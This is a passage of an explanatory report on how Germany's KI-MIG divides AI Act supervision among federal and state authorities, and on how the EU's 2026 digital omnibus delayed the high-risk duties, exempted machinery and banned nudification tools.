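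The Speyer study had found that centralising all supervision would take a constitutional amendment or a treaty with the states. In its October statement, the Datenschutzkonferenz explained what was wrong with the ministry's draft. The states normally carry out federal laws, and a federal agency can take over only where the federation has the power to legislate. The ministry relied on the federation's power over economic law, which covers a company that sells AI. But a state police force that builds a system for its own use doesn't take part in any market, and policing and schools are matters for the states. To check such a system, the Federal Network Agency would have to rule on questions of state police law. The city-state of Hamburg expected the agency to be efficient but objected that the draft did not distinguish between private companies and public bodies.

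The government gave way on this point. The bill the cabinet approved in February 2026 left the supervision of AI used by state bodies to authorities chosen under state law. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, promised "lean AI supervision" and no "additional bloated authority".

The state governments, however, did not want what their data protection authorities had fought for. In the Bundesrat they warned that different states might judge the same police software differently and would compete for the same few specialists. They asked to be allowed to hand the work to the Federal Network Agency by treaty. They also worried about cost. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the costs of draft laws, reported an estimate of €33.1 million a year for the states and €15.9 million for the federation. The states' one-off costs were estimated at only €28,000, which the Bundesrat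 called unrealistic.

### The KI-MIG as enacted

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026. In committee the day before, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel called the law good news for companies because it settled who was responsible for what. The Bundesrat consented on 10 July after an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee failed, Pappelbaum reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026).

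The final text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), divides market surveillance as follows:

| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | Everything that the law does not assign to others, including AI for managing workers and in critical infrastructure |
| Existing product safety authorities | AI in products they already check, such as medical devices and toys |
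| BaFin, the financial regulator | AI directly connected with regulated financial business, such as credit scoring |
| The chamber at the Federal Network Agency | High-risk AI for law enforcement, border control, the courts and democratic processes, unless a state body provides or uses it |
| Authorities chosen under state law | AI that state and local public bodies provide or use, and AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising |

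Many companies wanted a single authority but did not quite get one. A bank deals with BaFin over software that rates borrowers and with the Federal Network Agency over software that selects job applicants. If a private company sells a system to several state police forces, the chamber appears to supervise the company while each state supervises its own police. The Bundestag passed a resolution to keep pursuing a "one-stop shop".

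A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency helps other authorities on request and works towards uniform answers to legal questions, but it cannot bind the states. Kilian had proposed that any state authority departing from the centre's interpretation should have to explain why. This would have left the decision with the state, so it probably would not have amounted to mixed administration. The Bundestag chose a softer solution, a committee of federal and state authorities. Simmons & Simmons points out that, unlike the GDPR, the law has no binding procedure for resolving disagreements.

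Ehrig got much of what she had asked for on complaints. People can send them to the Federal Network Agency, which must forward them to the right authority and normally tell the complainant which authority is handling the case. The coordination centre must regularly involve civil society, trade unions, business and researchers, but there is no independent advisory board. The only register the German law adds is for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and the public cannot see it. The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems.

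The Federal Network Agency could have too few staff to supervise AI. The bill planned 43 posts there, about ten of them for general administration. Kilian says Spain's specialised AI agency has around 55 employees, though its range of tasks is slightly narrower and Spain's AI industry is much smaller. The government must review the new structure within 18 months and again within three years.

### What became of the chamber and the state authorities' claim

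The chamber survived with the same three members and the same guarantee against instructions, but with far fewer cases, because state bodies use more AI than federal ones. It must report to the Bundestag every year, for the first time by 31 March 2027. Neither the chamber nor any other authority can fine public bodies under the KI-MIG, although Simmons & Simmons doubts that EU law allows a complete exemption. Before acting against a public body, an authority must let the responsible ministry or other supervisor comment. It can skip this step in an emergency, but not when the body is a law enforcement authority. The chamber cannot review whether the police met the legal conditions for using a high-risk system in an individual case.

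The data protection authorities lost their claim to supervise federal bodies under the AI Act, but they keep their powers under the GDPR. They had also asked for an explicit rule giving them the final word on data protection questions, but the KI-MIG only requires other authorities to involve them when a case touches on data protection. In Austria, by contrast, the data protection authority is preparing to supervise AI in certain sectors despite budget cuts, according to Schmidl's *Herausforderungen für DSB durch KI-VO und Datenregulierung*.

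The question is still open in the German states. The KI-MIG lets each state choose who supervises AI in its police, schools and offices. A state can choose its data protection authority or, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), delegate the work to the Federal Network Agency. But Article 74(8) also applies to the states for police and courts. A state that does not choose its data protection authority for these areas must choose another authority that is equally independent. If it chooses the chamber in Bonn, it will face the same objection Kamp raised in 2025.

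## Whether to delay and simplify the AI Act: the digital omnibus

EU governments began discussing a delay to parts of the AI Act before Germany had named its AI authorities. A little over a year later, in July 2026, the EU adopted the digital omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems and changed several other rules. An omnibus is a law that amends many existing rules at once. This one was part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law.

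### The call for delay in Luxembourg

The EU's telecommunications ministers discussed a delay in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. According to heise online, Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, asked the Commission for another two years before some parts of the Act took effect. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, was open to longer deadlines because the technical standards were late. Caroline Stage Olsen, the Danish digital minister, went much further and called for a general halt to new digital rules. She also wanted to reform the GDPR to remove obstacles to AI development. heise's report leaves out a proposal from Poland, which chaired the Council at the time. According to Agence Europe, its state secretary Dariusz Standerski promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act.

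Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, avoided a clear commitment. She warned that even discussing a delay made companies less willing to apply EU rules. But heise online reported that she also told the ministers a partial postponement remained possible if the standards came too late.

A month later, 50 European business leaders asked for a two-year postponement of the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The Commission refused. heise online reported under its headline that the Commission was sticking to its timeframe, which was true of the model rules due that August. The article also repeated Virkkunen's exception for late preparatory work, so attentive readers had notice of what came in November. Less helpfully, it told "users" to prepare for new obligations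 within four weeks, although the August 2025 duties fell on model providers and public authorities. Neither heise report names its author.

### Why late standards mattered

The Act's duties do not legally depend on harmonised standards, but without them a company must decide for itself what counts as compliance with requirements such as adequate human oversight, and convince the supervisory authority that its decision was sound. The case for delay was therefore about cost and legal certainty. Small firms without a legal department had the most to gain from a delay.

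The Commission accepted this case, though apparently only at a late stage. On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft omnibus did not postpone the AI rules. In the leaked text, which CMS's *LEAKED* (2025) summarises, the main relief on timing was an extra year for existing generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. On 19 November the Commission published a proposal that also delayed the high-risk duties.

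The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards, guidance and other tools were missing, and member states were late in naming authorities and testing bodies. Governments that wanted more time, including Germany's, had thus helped create the need for it. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million.

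The Commission did not assess the impact of the changes because it considered them "technical in nature". It also expected the Act to affect fundamental rights as before, because the same systems would have to meet the same requirements. That reasoning leaves out the delay itself. A requirement that starts in December 2027 does not help a job applicant whom a biased program rejects early that year.

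### A start date tied to the standards

Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support tools were available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, they would start six months after that confirmation for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the confirmation came too late or never came, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

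For example, if the Commission had confirmed the tools on 1 December 2026, the duties for hiring software would have begun on 1 June 2027 and those for a medical device on 1 December 2027. Confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference for hiring software, because the final date would have arrived first.

KI Bundesverband (2025), the German AI Association, welcomed the proposal and recognised several of its long-standing demands in it. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, called the draft a first ray of hope for AI companies in Europe. But the movable date would have made planning hard, because the Commission would have made the decision and a company might have learned only six months ahead when it had to comply.

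Members of the European Parliament replaced the mechanism with fixed dates. The responsible committees voted for this by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, after noting that key standards might miss the August 2026 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for the fixed dates.

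The Commission proposed a flexible start, and the fixed dates adopted instead are the latest ones its proposal allowed. Companies therefore got the longest delay on offer and know when it ends. If the standards arrive early, the people the rules protect will still have to wait. Companies also lost the guarantee of a gap between the arrival of the standards and the start of their duties.

### ZVEI and the exemption for industrial products

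Part of German industry wanted some products exempted from the AI Act, as well as more time to comply. When the German cabinet approved the KI-MIG bill in February 2026, Sarah Bäumchen, managing director of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, told heise online that the bill could not repair the Act's "fundamental design flaws". Bäumchen objected to double regulation, which the association believes creates legal uncertainty and drives up costs. The AI Act should not apply to products covered by laws such as the Machinery Regulation and the Medical Devices Regulation, Bäumchen argued, because those laws already covered AI safety explicitly.

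Parliament wanted the Act to largely exclude AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices, toys, connected cars and industrial machinery. According to Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation*, this demand caused the talks between Parliament and the Council to collapse at the end of April. Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026.

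Negotiators reached a compromise on 7 May after nine hours in the third round of talks, as Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports. Machinery got its own regime, while medical devices and toys stayed under the Act. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements apply from 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, logs and incident reports, and give a consistent level of protection.

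The lawmakers thus did not fully accept ZVEI's premise, since the Commission would not need to add these requirements if the Machinery Regulation already dealt with AI adequately. According to the recitals, the AI Act complements product law by covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, but it could overlap with the Machinery Regulation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC thought the exemption went too far. Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, report its warning that machines would drop out of AI supervision even though people could be hurt when they fail. The warning is overstated if the Commission writes equivalent rules on time. But the list of AI Act provisions those rules must reflect omits Article 26, which sets duties for companies *using* high-risk systems. A factory operator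 may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than a hospital.

BEUC also feared that the Commission could later remove other products from the Act through a back door. The adopted clause is narrower. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit individual requirements for products such as medical devices, but it may limit them only if other EU law protects people at least as well. Parliament or the Council can block such a decision.

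For all products that remain under the Act, an AI function no longer counts as a safety component if it merely helps the user, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that suggests a washing programme should therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, but they should still apply to software that stops a machine before it injures someone.

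### The case against delay

More than 40 civil society groups signed a letter against the omnibus in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, they argued that the omnibus was presented as simplification but cut fundamental rights protections, particularly around biometric identification and AI in schools.

Delay also affects competition, because a firm that had documented its system and tested its data for August 2026 had already paid for work that a slower rival could now put off. Virkkunen's remark in Luxembourg points to the same problem, since companies that expect a postponement have little reason to start early.

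Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*. The 174 abstentions suggest that support had weakened since March. The Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

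### What the new dates mean in practice

| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening software | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of output by generative AI already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

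Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. The original timetable required it to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from August 2026. It now has until December 2027, sixteen months longer. Until then, the Federal Network Agency, which supervises such software in Germany, cannot enforce those requirements against the company. Rejected applicants still have some legal protection under data protection and anti-discrimination law.

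For some products the delay may last much longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The omnibus moved this cut-off too, and under its recitals one unit sold in time also covers later units of the same model. If the company launches its program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Frequent redesigns will bring much other software under the rules, but companies can benefit from launching just before the deadline and then changing little.

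An infusion pump may use AI to detect a dangerous dose. If the pump needs an outside safety assessment, the AI is high-risk, and its duties start a year later, in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The maker must comply with the Medical Devices Regulation throughout, so inspectors already check the pump's safety. No comparable product law covers the hiring program, yet it got the longer postponement.

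### The other changes

The omnibus also added a prohibition that the Commission had not proposed. In early 2026, users of the chatbot Grok created millions of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes within days, according to Glismann and Köver. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

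The ban covers tools built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. People who use an AI system in their work break the ban only if they use it to make such material. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance feared that limiting the ban to "identifiable" people would create loopholes.

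The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak promised that by the end of the year women and girls "will be safe from horrific nudifier apps", according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). That was too optimistic, because the ban lets authorities act against providers but does not remove software that people have already downloaded.

Lawmakers were also strict about marking generated content. The leaked draft would have given systems already on the market until August 2027 to comply, but the adopted law gave them only until 2 December 2026. New systems have had to mark their output since August.

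The adopted text keeps the duty to train staff but weakens it. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to replace this duty with one on itself and the member states to promote knowledge of AI. It had also wanted to abolish the public registration of systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk class, but Parliament and the Council kept the registration and only shortened the form.

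Smaller companies got simpler documentation and easier access to supervised test environments. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* puts the upper limit for this relief at 750 employees and €150 million in revenue.

The AI Office gained exclusive supervision of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also makes the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sectors. The AI Office therefore normally supervises ChatGPT, while the Federal Network Agency supervises a German start-up that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model. The Commission estimated that the extra work, including a test environment for companies, would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs. That leaves 38 new posts, the number McNeil reported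 in 2026.

### Who got what they wanted

Wildberger got the later deadlines that Germany had favoured. The Czech government and the business leaders had asked for a two-year delay and got sixteen or twelve months, depending on the system. The business leaders did not get a delay for general-purpose models, whose rules started on time.

Stage Olsen did not get a halt to new digital rules, and the omnibus itself added a new rule. The GDPR reform moved to a separate bill, the data omnibus. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and want to make personal data available for AI training. They still need Parliament's agreement.

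ZVEI got what it wanted on machinery but not on medical devices. DIGITALEUROPE, a European technology association, called the outcome for medical technology a "missed opportunity", because most companies in the field are small and still face overlapping duties. The civil society groups could not stop the delay, though the register and part of the training duty were kept.

The Next Web described every concession in the deal as procedural. That is true of hiring software, whose requirements are unchanged, but not of machinery or the narrower definition of a safety component. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the opposite side to the civil society groups. Raposo considers the high-risk rules excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and concludes that Brussels has only gained time.

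Whether that time will be enough depends on the standards, and it is uncertain whether they are now on schedule. Joerg Heidrich, heise's legal counsel, called the postponement inevitable. In July 2026 the regulation still cited the delay in the standards as a reason for moving the dates. Under its recitals, the Commission should ensure that standards and guidance arrive in good time, but there is no deadline for the standards. Guidance on reconciling the Act with product law is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after their sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the standards are late again, those duties will start anyway unless the EU amends the Act a second time.
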